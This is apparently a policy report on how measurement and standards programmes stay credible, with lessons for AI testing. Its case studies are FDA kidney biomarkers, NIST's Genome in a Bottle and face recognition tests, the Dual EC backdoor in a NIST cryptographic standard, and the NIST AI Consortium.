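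Some evidence suggests that companies use the human panel. C-Path (2026) describes case studies from several companies that used the markers to help decide on doses and whether to continue with a drug. It also reports that more registered trials have named such markers as safety measures since 2018. Employees of Genentech, Merck and C-Path wrote these case studies, so they are hardly neutral, and successes are more likely than failures to become case studies.

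The incentives are weaker once a drug has become valuable. In 2008 DOTmed reported that companies did not have to measure the seven rat markers, but had to submit the results if they did. A company worried about bad results could choose not to measure them. Companies also use the human panel to support a conclusion that a drug is *not* harming the kidneys, and in that case a marker that too often misses damage works in their favour. Companies must also run the traditional tests, which provides some protection.

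### Slow decisions, company data and restricted access

The rat markers took about two years from the consortium's launch to acceptance. Few biomarkers have been accepted that quickly since. In *Data Driven Insights*, the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research counted only eight biomarkers that the FDA qualified between 2007 and July 2025. Applicants took a median of 31 months to develop a qualification plan, and the FDA took 14 months to review one, twice its target. By January 2026 the total had reached 11, with 63 projects in development, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. These totals appear to count a group of markers, such as the seven rat markers, as one biomarker.

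Some of this delay reflects how hard the evidence is to get, since researchers can't biopsy healthy volunteers' kidneys to check whether a urine test was right. The agency's reviews were also slow. It aims to review a full package within 10 months, but it had the GLDH package for almost two years, going by the date of receipt in its *Qualification Determination Letter*.

Another criticism is that the companies chose the markers, ran most of the experiments and graded most of the slides. The reviewers limited the companies' influence by asking for raw data, rejecting their preferred analysis and publishing objections with the decision, much as the Health Effects Institute's review committee does. They could also withhold something the companies wanted. It helped that the rats mostly received compounds already known to be toxic or harmless to the kidneys, so a company with a bad result would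 have lost a candidate test rather than a product. AI developers have more to lose when they test their own new models.

However, the FDA was judging the work of a consortium it had helped launch. It had also advised the consortium and supplied some of the data on KIM-1. All ten members of its review team later joined company scientists in writing *Renal biomarker qualification submission* (Dieterle, Sistare, Goodsaid and colleagues, 2010), an account of the process. C-Path now gets 56% of its funding from the FDA and its parent department. The published criticisms are good evidence that the reviewers did their job, but the agency also had an interest in making its new programme succeed.

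Outsiders have trouble checking the consortium's evidence. Its members have shared more than 90 animal studies and over ten human ones with each other, and C-Path runs a data repository for "qualified" researchers from industry and universities. The FDA published its 2009 review but restricted access to the files on individual rats. Readers can learn that two pathologists disagreed about 42% of the Novartis rats in the recheck, but can't use the files to see which pathologist the marker readings support.

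## Genome in a Bottle and face recognition: reference samples and blind tests at NIST

When the two pathologists disagreed about the rats in the kidney study, nobody had a more reliable answer to settle it. NIST has dealt with this kind of problem in two long-running programmes, which differ in who runs the test. In Genome in a Bottle, a consortium of companies, laboratories and government agencies works out the correct sequence of a person's DNA and publishes it, so that any laboratory can check its own results against it. In the face recognition tests, developers give their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes each developer's scores by name.

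### Agreeing on one woman's DNA

A person inherits two copies of the genome, each about 3 billion letters long. Sequencing machines can't read a copy from end to end, and the most common ones read fragments of 100 to 250 letters. Software then finds where each fragment fits on a standard human genome and lists the variants, the places where the person's DNA differs from the standard. Doctors search that list for the cause of a disease, so both missed variants and false ones can do harm.

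Sequencing machines and programs make different mistakes, and in 2012 laboratories had no widely accepted way to measure them. The Genome in a Bottle Consortium (2012) gave this as the reason it was formed, in a work plan that followed a NIST workshop in April. Krol (2015) reports in *Genome in a Bottle Uncapped* that several federal agencies sponsored the effort. NIST hosts the consortium, and anyone may join or attend its workshops.

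The first DNA came from a woman in Utah who had given it in 1980 for an unrelated study. The consortium compared 14 sets of sequencing data and resolved the differences between them, according to EGA's *Synthetic data*. *An analytical workflow for accurate variant discovery in highly divergent regions* reports that the consortium used seven programs to place the fragments and three to find variants.

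The consortium looks for signs of bias at each position and discounts the methods that show them. If the methods disagree and nothing explains why, or if all of them may be wrong, it leaves the region out. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes these rules. A majority vote between methods would have failed wherever most of them shared a weakness. For example, three methods might read a letter as A while a fourth reads it as G. If the first three rely on short fragments that fit equally well in two places, they may all have put the fragments in the wrong place.

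In May 2015 NIST issued the woman's DNA as the world's first genome reference material. Each vial holds 10 micrograms. The answer key is a separate file that anyone can download, along with a map of the regions where the consortium trusts the key. A laboratory sequences the DNA from the vial and compares the variants it finds with the key, counting only those in the trusted regions.

### How leaving out hard regions flattered the scores

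The 2014 version of the key covered about 77% of the letters on the 22 chromosomes other than X and Y, according to *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing*. The rest was mostly DNA that is hard to read, such as long stretches repeated in several near-identical copies. This gap was serious for medicine. The same review cites a large study in which one in seven disease-causing variants was difficult to detect with short fragments.

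Later versions used machines that read 10,000 letters or more at a time, enough to tell many of the copies apart. Wagner and colleagues tested one standard short-fragment method against an older key and their new one, using the DNA of a man known as HG002:

| | Older key (version 3.3.2) | 2022 key (version 4.2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ordinary chromosomes covered | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| Single-letter variants in the key | 3,030,495 | 3,367,208 |
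| Variants the method missed | 1,960 | 16,615 |
| Missed variants in hard-to-map regions | 1,381 | 15,220 |
| Share missed | about 0.06% | about 0.5% |

The method was the same in both columns. The new key had only 11% more single-letter variants, but the number of misses rose more than eightfold. Dividing the extra misses by the extra variants suggests that the method missed about 4% of the variants the new key added. This estimate is rough because the new key also removed some doubtful entries.

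One of the genes affected is PMS2, which helps repair DNA. Another stretch of DNA nearly duplicates many of its parts, so short fragments from the two are easy to confuse. The older key covered 26% of the gene, so a laboratory could have scored almost perfectly on it with a method that read PMS2 badly. The new key covers 86%.

Public contests showed the same effect. precisionFDA, a platform run by the FDA, held "Truth Challenges" with the consortium in 2016 and 2020. *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* reports that the 2016 winners' error rates for single-letter variants rose as much as tenfold when the organisers scored them against the newer key. The consortium disclosed the gaps by publishing the map of trusted regions with every version, but a user who saw only the headline score could easily have taken it as the accuracy for the whole genome.

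### Who marks the answer key

Many of the consortium's contributors sell sequencing machines or software. The 2022 paper has co-authors from Pacific Biosciences, 10x Genomics and Google, among others. Each company would benefit if the answer key agreed with its own product's readings, but an error that favours one company tends to hurt a rival, which can use data to challenge it. Cigarette makers had no such reason to challenge one another's use of ventilation holes.

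Competition does less to correct a weakness that most contributors share. The older key relied mainly on short fragments, and its errors sometimes caused correct results from newer machines to be marked wrong. When researchers examined 60 apparent false alarms from an accurate long-read method, they found the key was probably wrong in 20 of them. The 2022 version corrected or excluded all 20.

Before releasing a new version of the answer key, the consortium asks outside experts to look for errors in it. Its rule is that when a good method disagrees with the key, the method should be wrong at least half the time. For the 2022 version, volunteers compared 13 sets of results with a draft, and the developer of each set examined a random sample of its disagreements. The developers judged the key correct in 96% of cases in regions the older version covered and 91% in newly added regions. As co-authors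 of the paper, they may have been lenient, but judging the key correct meant admitting errors in their own results.

The consortium made two further checks. A child's variants should nearly always come from a parent, and the consortium has sequenced HG002's mother and father. Only 0.05% of the family's 4.97 million variants did not fit the rules of inheritance, and some of those appear to be real new mutations. The team also used Sanger sequencing, an older and slower method, to re-read parts of PMS2 and 20 other difficult genes in seven people. This confirmed 1,516 variants and contradicted five.

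These checks don't stop developers from training their software on a public answer key. *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* notes that methods based on deep learning depend on the key for training. A program may then do better on HG002 than on a patient's genome. The organisers of the 2020 contest, which drew 64 entries from 20 teams (Proffitt, 2020, *Truth Challenge v2*), therefore withheld the answers for two of the genomes until entries had closed. They could do this only because those answers were new, since a key can't be used for a blind test once it has been published.

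The samples also have limits. The seven people whose DNA underlies the 2022 key are of European, Ashkenazi Jewish or Han Chinese ancestry, so the scores may not hold for people of other ancestries. The Utah woman's consent did not cover commercial redistribution of her DNA. NIST chose the other six from the Personal Genome Project because they had consented to it.

### The 2026 genome

*A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, August 2026) presents a nearly complete sequence of both copies of HG002's genome. The team found no detectable errors in 99.4% of the sequence and estimates about one mistake per 8 million letters. The sequence adds 701 million letters that the 2022 key left out of the ordinary chromosomes, as well as both sex chromosomes. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in a long series of repeated genes that help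 cells make proteins.

The best methods had been scoring close to 0.999 out of 1 on the consortium's benchmarks. To see what such scores can miss, Hansen and colleagues checked an earlier reconstruction of HG002's genome letter by letter and found 66,544 errors. Only 30,505 of these were in regions covered by the variant key, even in an updated draft, so a conventional test would have missed more than half.

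Laboratories can't simply replace the old scores, because nobody has yet standardised whole-genome measures for clinical use (The Pathologist, *A Closer Look at the Complete Genome* (2026)). The consortium is turning the new sequence into the familiar kind of variant keys. In May 2026 it also released draft keys for a pancreatic cancer and asked its members for comments (*New GIAB preprint about HG008 assembly and new benchmarks* (2026)).

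### Face recognition tests: NIST runs the software

NIST has tested face recognition for more than two decades, and since 2017 it has accepted new software continuously. Developers from any country can take part for free. They send a compiled program, without the source code, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The test photographs come from government agencies, and NIST withholds them from developers, who therefore can't train on them or tune their software to them.

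The tests cover two tasks. In one-to-one matching, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a face, as the police do when they have a photograph of an unknown suspect. The software makes a false positive error when it matches two different people, and a false negative error when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

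The best-known results come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a 2019 study by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In one-to-one matching of the application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter.

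Suppose a company sets its software so that it wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000 from one group. If the rate for another group is 100 times higher, the software wrongly accepts one in 100. Given 50,000 impostors from each group, it would accept five from the first and 500 from the second, a difference that an average over both groups would hide.

Some of the more accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, and supporters of the technology complained that news coverage played this down. Because NIST reported results for each algorithm by name, buyers could see which ones had the problem. Developers supplied the software but could not choose the photographs or keep a bad result out of the report.

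Both the software and the programme have changed since these results. In 2023 NIST split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identification, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers related tasks such as spotting fake or manipulated photographs. In 2024 NIST published a test, under the Face Analysis programme, of six programs that estimate a person's age. Interest in such programs had grown because of laws that restrict what children can see online.

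### Whose faces, and who uses the rankings

NIST's face recognition tests were independent of developers, but their source of photographs still drew criticism. In a 2019 *Slate* article, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected that the tests relied on people who had never agreed to take part, including visa applicants, arrested people who had since died, and children in images of sexual abuse. The abuse images have a real use in the programme, since investigators try to identify abused children. But the people photographed had no choice, whereas Genome in a Bottle selected volunteers who had consented to wide reuse.

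The photographs in the 2019 study also differ from those in some of the most controversial uses of face recognition. None came from social media or video surveillance, and most subjects had knowingly faced a camera, though the border images were of lower quality. A police search may start with a blurred frame from a shop's security camera, and an algorithm that does well on visa photographs could do much worse on such an image. For the visa and immigration pictures, the researchers had to use country of birth as a stand-in for race.

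Some of the agencies that supply the images are also customers for the software. They want to know which products work, much as SEMATECH's members wanted to know which machines worked. They may also want the public to trust face recognition, which would give the government its own stake in the results.

Companies advertise their rankings. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, ranked in the top ten in NIST's one-to-one matching test in October 2021. The company promoted the result, but Kashmir Hill pointed out in the *New York Times* that the test had not measured Clearview's main business, finding an unknown face in an enormous database. Clearview also did well in NIST's one-to-many test the following month, though that test used a much smaller database than Clearview's. Developers choose which software to submit, so customers may not get the version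 that ranked well.

Some companies do not take part in NIST's tests. Amazon, which had marketed its face recognition service to the police, did not submit it for the 2019 study. According to the *Washington Post*, the company had said that NIST's test could not easily examine a cloud-based system. The service ran on Amazon's servers, while NIST needed a program it could install.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

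In July 2026 NIST extended the blind-test model to AI more broadly through a new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Organisations can supply a suitable dataset and a task, and NIST keeps both the dataset and the submitted models in a closed environment. In return, the data provider learns how leading models perform on its problem without building a test itself.

Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST tests models in the order they arrive. In the early phases, it chooses among proposed datasets by how easy they are to add and how much they are likely to matter. NIST will post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation that sent it, according to its *AITE Overview*. The NIST (2026) road map adds that a public leaderboard will show each score's margin of error.

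A company that supplies a dataset knows what is in it, so the test can't be blind for that company's own model. NIST will need to keep those scores separate from the rest. Data providers also have a good deal of influence over the agenda, because NIST can test only the tasks that someone offers or its own staff create.

Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on safety, but the first three tests all involve interpreting images, and none looks for dangerous abilities:

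| Task | Number of test items | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Recognise the state of a tiny electronic device from a measurement plot |
| Genomics | 10,000 | Decide whether a list of DNA variants matches a picture of sequencing data |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event |

The genomics task combines NIST's two models. Justin Zook, who co-leads Genome in a Bottle, is responsible for it. The correct answers come from a very accurate genome sequence that experts confirmed. The items concentrate on difficult regions of the genome, which avoids the inflated scores that the early answer keys produced. The score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct one.

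In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* showed scores for a single unnamed "example model". The model had an average error rate of 0.56 on the genomics task, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57. A model that ignored the pictures and always answered "all correct" would have an error rate of 0.50, slightly better than the example model's.

The evaluation period opened that month, so AITE had not yet published a result that a company disliked. NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. NIST's face recognition rankings carried a similar disclaimer, but companies still advertised their rankings.

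### What each model needs

Genome in a Bottle depends on there being a correct answer, even if no one has found it yet. HG002 has a particular letter at each position in his DNA, and better sequencing machines can reveal errors in earlier versions of the answer key. Some AI tests also have correct answers of this kind. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and a program either breaks into a test network or fails to. For such tasks, rival developers could agree on the answers, publish them with a list of doubtful items, and let others find mistakes.

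The answer to "could this model help a beginner make a biological weapon?" depends on the beginner, the time allowed and what counts as help. Experts can agree on a definition, but choosing one is partly a policy decision. Even where each answer is clear, the score depends on the number of attempts and the tools available. A consortium could give several laboratories the same frozen model, as a rough equivalent of NIST's vial of DNA, and measure how much their scores differ. That would expose differences between their methods, but it would not show which score was right. The NIST AI Consortium's task groups would be one place to try it.

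Public answer keys also lose their usefulness faster in AI. A sequencing program can learn the quirks of HG002's genome, but a language model may absorb an entire answer key from the internet during training, even if its developer didn't intend it. A shared key is therefore more useful for checking a laboratory's methods than for ranking new models.

A blind test avoids that problem but requires a tester who can run the system without the developer. This was simple for face recognition because the software was small enough to hand over and did a narrow job with few settings. The companies with the strongest AI models have good reasons to guard them and may allow access only through their own servers. NIST would then have to send its test items to the company being tested, which could record them. A contract can forbid this, but NIST would have to trust the company to obey it. CAISSI, the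 US government's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until 2026, faces the same question of access when it tests models.

A tester working alone can also get a score that is too low, as happened to OpenAI's model on ARC Prize's puzzle games. To guard against this, the tester could let developers recommend settings in advance, then publish the results with and without those settings. The tester would still choose the questions, run the test and release the scores.

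## Dual EC: a standard compromised by a government partner

NIST's independence from software developers made its face recognition rankings more credible. In cryptography, the threat to its independence came from another part of the government. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a method supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA both protects US government communications and intercepts other people's. Dual EC very probably contained a back door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read supposedly secure messages.

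### How someone could predict random numbers

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. Anyone who can guess the key can read the message, so keys must be unpredictable. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses a random number generator to stretch that supply into as many numbers as it needs.

At each step the generator updates a hidden number, its state, and calculates an output from it. Some outputs become secret keys, and others are sent unencrypted over the internet while two computers set up a secure connection. An eavesdropper who could work out the state from an unencrypted output could calculate every later output, including the keys.

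Dual EC's calculations used two published constants, P and Q. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that links them. The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points mathematicians can add together, but the trick also works with whole numbers. In this invented example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The designer sets Q to 5, picks 3 as the secret number, and publishes P as 10, the remainder left by 5³, or 125.

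| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The device, whose state is 7, sends out a number | 5⁷ | 17 |
| The device calculates its next state | 10⁷ | 14 |
| The eavesdropper sees 17 and raises it to the secret power | 17³ | 14 |
| Both can now calculate the next output | 5¹⁴ | 13 |

The eavesdropper never learns that the first state was 7. The shortcut works because 17³ equals (5⁷)³, which equals (5³)⁷, or 10⁷. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret 3 by trial and error, but even the smallest version of Dual EC used numbers with up to 78 digits.

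Dual EC also dropped 16 bits from each result before releasing it, so an eavesdropper had to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, tested the attack with their own Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. A larger team including Bernstein and Lange later attacked products from RSA Security and Microsoft, again with substitute constants, because the secret number behind the official ones is not public. On a small research cluster, the attacks' worst-case times ranged from three seconds to three hours.

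### How Dual EC got into the standard

NIST began work on new random number generators in 1998 with X9, an industry committee that writes standards for financial services, according to NIST (2013). NIST and the NSA both took part, and the NSA contributed Dual EC. X9 sells its standards, so few outside experts read them. Bernstein and colleagues also report that the US delegation persuaded the International Organization for Standardization to base its own standard on X9's draft, including Dual EC. The international standard came out in 2005, a year before NIST's.

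John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public half of a pair whose private half was a random number. An eavesdropper would need that private number. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered.

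By 2005, members of X9 knew that a back door was possible. Two researchers at the encryption company Certicom had realized this by January, but they apparently applied for a patent without telling the committee. When Ferguson raised the problem, the NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices already using them to qualify for government certification. NIST added instructions for generating other constants but advised against using them, and a product could be certified only if it used the NSA's constants.

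The NSA's argument was weak, as the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel points out in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by outside advisers. Two devices can communicate even if they generate their random numbers differently, so NIST could have accepted other constants without disrupting existing products.

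NIST missed another chance in 2006, when researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's outputs were slightly biased. Dropping more bits from each output would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

An auditor looking for corporate influence would have found little wrong with this process. The companies on the committee had no obvious reason to want predictable keys, but they didn't stop the NSA. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the review, explains that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one determined backer.

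### The 2007 warning and the 2013 disclosures

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting it. *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) brought the warning to a wider audience that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

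NIST had revised the standard that March, adding a step to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state. It also made the back door easier to use. In the 2006 version, a device could often block an eavesdropper by mixing fresh data into the state before each request, but the revision removed much of that protection. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected the earlier outputs without helping an eavesdropper.

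Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use a method as suspect and slow as Dual EC. But more than 50 certified software or hardware modules included it, and it was the default in RSA Security's widely sold BSAFE library.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

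Within days of the first reports, NIST told people to stop using Dual EC. It dropped the method from its draft guidance the next April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the final version in June 2015 (*NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation*, 2015), almost eight years after the conference talk.

The evidence against the NSA is strong but circumstantial. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, considered a back door almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer, saw no clear sign that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined Dual EC. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account doesn't explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer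 Q, or why it would pay a company to make Dual EC its default.

NIST's reputation would have suffered even if the NSA had never kept the secret number. NIST should have asked whether to publish a method that could have a back door, rather than whether it believed this one did.

### What the 2014 advisers found

NIST's standing advisory committee recruited seven outside experts, including Felten, Preneel, Rivest and Lipner. Federal law prevented the seven from writing a joint report, so the detailed findings are their individual opinions. The committee then issued its own, more general recommendations.

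When NIST adopted Dual EC, it had too few cryptographers, and none of them specialised in elliptic curves. In a draft passage on the method's security, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers in place of the "handful" NIST had in 2014.

NIST also kept poor records. Its staff had handled comments informally and struggled to reconstruct who had decided what. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but could not tell whether the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or NIST had been complicit. The experts had not seen NIST's correspondence with the NSA, because the NSA was still reviewing it for release.

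NIST depended on the NSA partly because the law required NIST to consult it. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could refer a dispute over a security technique to cabinet secretaries and eventually the president, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought people might have read this as an NSA veto. A 2010 agreement dropped the procedure but still required a joint working group to review new techniques before the public saw them. The committee recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

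Excluding the NSA altogether would also have meant losing good advice. In the 1970s the agency changed part of the Data Encryption Standard, and academics realised years later that the change protected it against an attack they hadn't known about at the time. But the NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break. An agency that wants both to strengthen and to weaken encryption can give good and bad advice on the same standard, and NIST needed its own experts to tell them apart.

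In its response, NIST (2015) committed an extra $6 million to cryptography and related work. It promised to publish comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to let outsiders appeal if it broke its own procedures. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, also promised that standards would name NSA co-authors, but judged that procedural changes were mostly not enough. Kelsey put more weight on in-house expertise and a change of culture at NIST.

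### An open competition for quantum-resistant encryption

NIST had already used a better method to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, an international competition that ended in 2000. Several of the 2014 experts held this up as a model. In December 2016, NIST opened another competition, for encryption that could withstand a large quantum computer, which could break the public-key methods then in general use.

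Anyone in the world could enter. NIST received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. Entrants had to supply a full specification and working code, which NIST posted online so that anyone, including rival teams, could look for flaws. NIST narrowed the field over several rounds and published reports explaining its choices.

Outsiders broke many of the entries, some of them late in the process. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM showed that a weekend on a laptop was enough to recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist. That July, NIST chose four methods to standardise and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

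These attacks made the flaws public before NIST standardized either method. With Dual EC, the warning came after publication, and NIST took six years to act on it. The competition also gave researchers a reason to attempt such attacks, since breaking a prominent candidate can establish a cryptographer's reputation.

SIKE also shows that a method's survival is weak evidence of its security. Experts had been able to attack it for more than four and a half years before an attack succeeded, and that attack used a theorem from 1997. NIST partly guarded against such surprises by choosing methods that rely on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery would be less likely to break them all.

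The first three standards came out in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call for entries. The delay mattered because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available. An AI evaluation that took as long to agree on would be obsolete before anyone used it.

Some doubts about the NSA remained despite the openness about the candidates. Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the agency during the competition.

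### Secrecy in AI tests

The NSA's influence on Dual EC was a form of capture by the convener, in which the government steers a technical body towards an aim that the body's users don't share. In AI, a government might similarly want its own country's models to look safe or a foreign competitor's to look dangerous. White House control of staff at the US government's AI testing centre would make it easier to apply pressure.

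Company employees and academics exposed the problem with Dual EC because they could read the standard and were free to talk about it. AI researchers may be less able to do either, since the NIST AI Consortium limits its members' public statements and evaluators have good reasons to keep some test content secret. A published AI test can end up in a model's training data, and detailed questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. Cryptographers, by contrast, can publish a well-designed cipher in full because its security depends only on the key.

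A government tester may be telling the truth when it says it chose its questions through a secure, classified process, but outsiders will be no more able to check than they were with Dual EC. The tester could still publish its scoring rules, the names of the agencies that contributed questions, and any objections from reviewers. It could also let vetted experts from outside government examine the secret questions and publish their verdict without its approval.

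## The NIST AI Consortium, 2023 to 2026

After the Dual EC affair, NIST promised to be more open about how it wrote its cryptography standards. It made a similar promise in November 2023, when it invited organisations to join a new AI consortium whose work would be "open and transparent". By July 2026 it was telling members that they could describe the consortium publicly only by using a paragraph NIST had written.

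### The 2023 call for members

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that gave NIST many new tasks. Three days later, in the notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and other government agencies to help build "a new measurement science" for AI, especially for the most capable models. One of the consortium's nine tasks was to develop benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm. Others covered red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), test environments, tools for authenticating digital content, and research on how people make sense of AI.

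NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The University of Maryland, a member, reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch on 8 February. That was 14 weeks after the first notice. In its launch bulletin, NIST placed the consortium under the AI Safety Institute, the testing centre now called CAISI.

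### Who joined

The first member list that NIST published has 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. The other 224 break down roughly as follows:

| Type of organisation | Entries | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 118 | 53% | OpenAI, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Deere |
| Non-profit, research and professional bodies | 53 | 24% | METR, RAND, Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Universities | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Ohio State |
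| Trade and industry bodies | 12 | 5% | Frontier Model Forum, National Retail Federation |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | State technology offices of California and Kansas |

A few entries could go in another row, such as non-profits whose own members are companies.

Few of the companies develop leading general-purpose models. Those that do include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the others mainly buy AI, including at least seven banks, the tractor maker Deere and the drug company Pfizer. Buyers have good reason to want accurate tests, as SEMATECH's chipmakers did when they tested other companies' machines. Some members sell advice or audits, including all of the Big Four accounting firms, which could earn more from standards that call for elaborate checks.

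The non-profits include METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and campaign groups that often criticise technology companies. The research arm of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, joined as a provisional member.

These numbers are a poor measure of influence, though. NIST's founding notice did not mention votes or a board, so a member's influence probably depends on how many people it can assign and what it can contribute. A large developer can assign a team and supply models that nobody else has. Some developers could also exert influence through other members. Microsoft owns GitHub, which is a separate member, and leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum.

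### What the consortium has produced

For most of 2024 the members met only online, according to George Washington University's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*. They first met in person in December, at the University of Maryland. NIST reported more than 290 members by then in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, but later gave the total as more than 280. Only members could attend the event, according to Werner (2024), writing on the website of BABL AI, an auditing company that took part.

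Members presented three pieces of work there. The table lists them alongside related documents from a timeline by NIST (2024) and a presentation by NIST (2026) to its advisory committee.

| Date | Work | Where NIST places it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Drafts for public comment on generative AI risks, secure software, synthetic content and international standards | NIST's own programme |
| December 2024 | A voluntary template for sharing risk management data, to accompany NIST's guidance on generative AI | The consortium |
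| December 2024 | Findings on how to test whether models could help people misuse chemistry or biology | The consortium |
| December 2024 | Assessments of safeguards against deliberate misuse | The consortium |
| By March 2026 | Outlines of two draft standards, on testing and on documentation | NIST's standards pilot project |
| By March 2026 | AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, on automated evaluations, statistics and monitoring after release | CAISSI, then called CAISI |

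Only the three items from the December meeting are clearly the consortium's own. NIST described their subjects but reported few of their findings, and it named no company that had used the template. Members may well have improved the other documents by commenting on drafts, but readers can't tell how much because NIST presents the evaluation guidance as the testing centre's work.

FedScoop's May 2026 article *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said it was unclear what the group had been doing, since NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, given NIST's account of the December 2024 meeting, but no one could use that account to repeat or check the work.

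The consortium may have been more useful as a contract for sharing information. In the March 2026 presentation, NIST counted the consortium's 290 or more member organisations among the partners whose agreements gave the testing centre access to private benchmarks and proprietary data on the spread of AI. It did not specify which members, if any, had supplied a benchmark.

### From "safe and trustworthy AI" to "super intelligence"

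The consortium's purpose changed with the administration. President Trump issued a new order on AI in January 2025. That April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that his directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which instructed NIST to convene the consortium to promote the development of AI. NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future plans in March 2026, and announced the new name and scope on 29 May.

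On 30 September 2026, Trump made "super intelligence" the official American term for AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Researchers usually reserve that phrase for systems far more capable than people. By 20 October, NIST had changed the consortium's membership page to use the new term.

NIST rewrote the consortium's aim both times:

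| Date | What the new measurement methods should do |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "promote the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "promote the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

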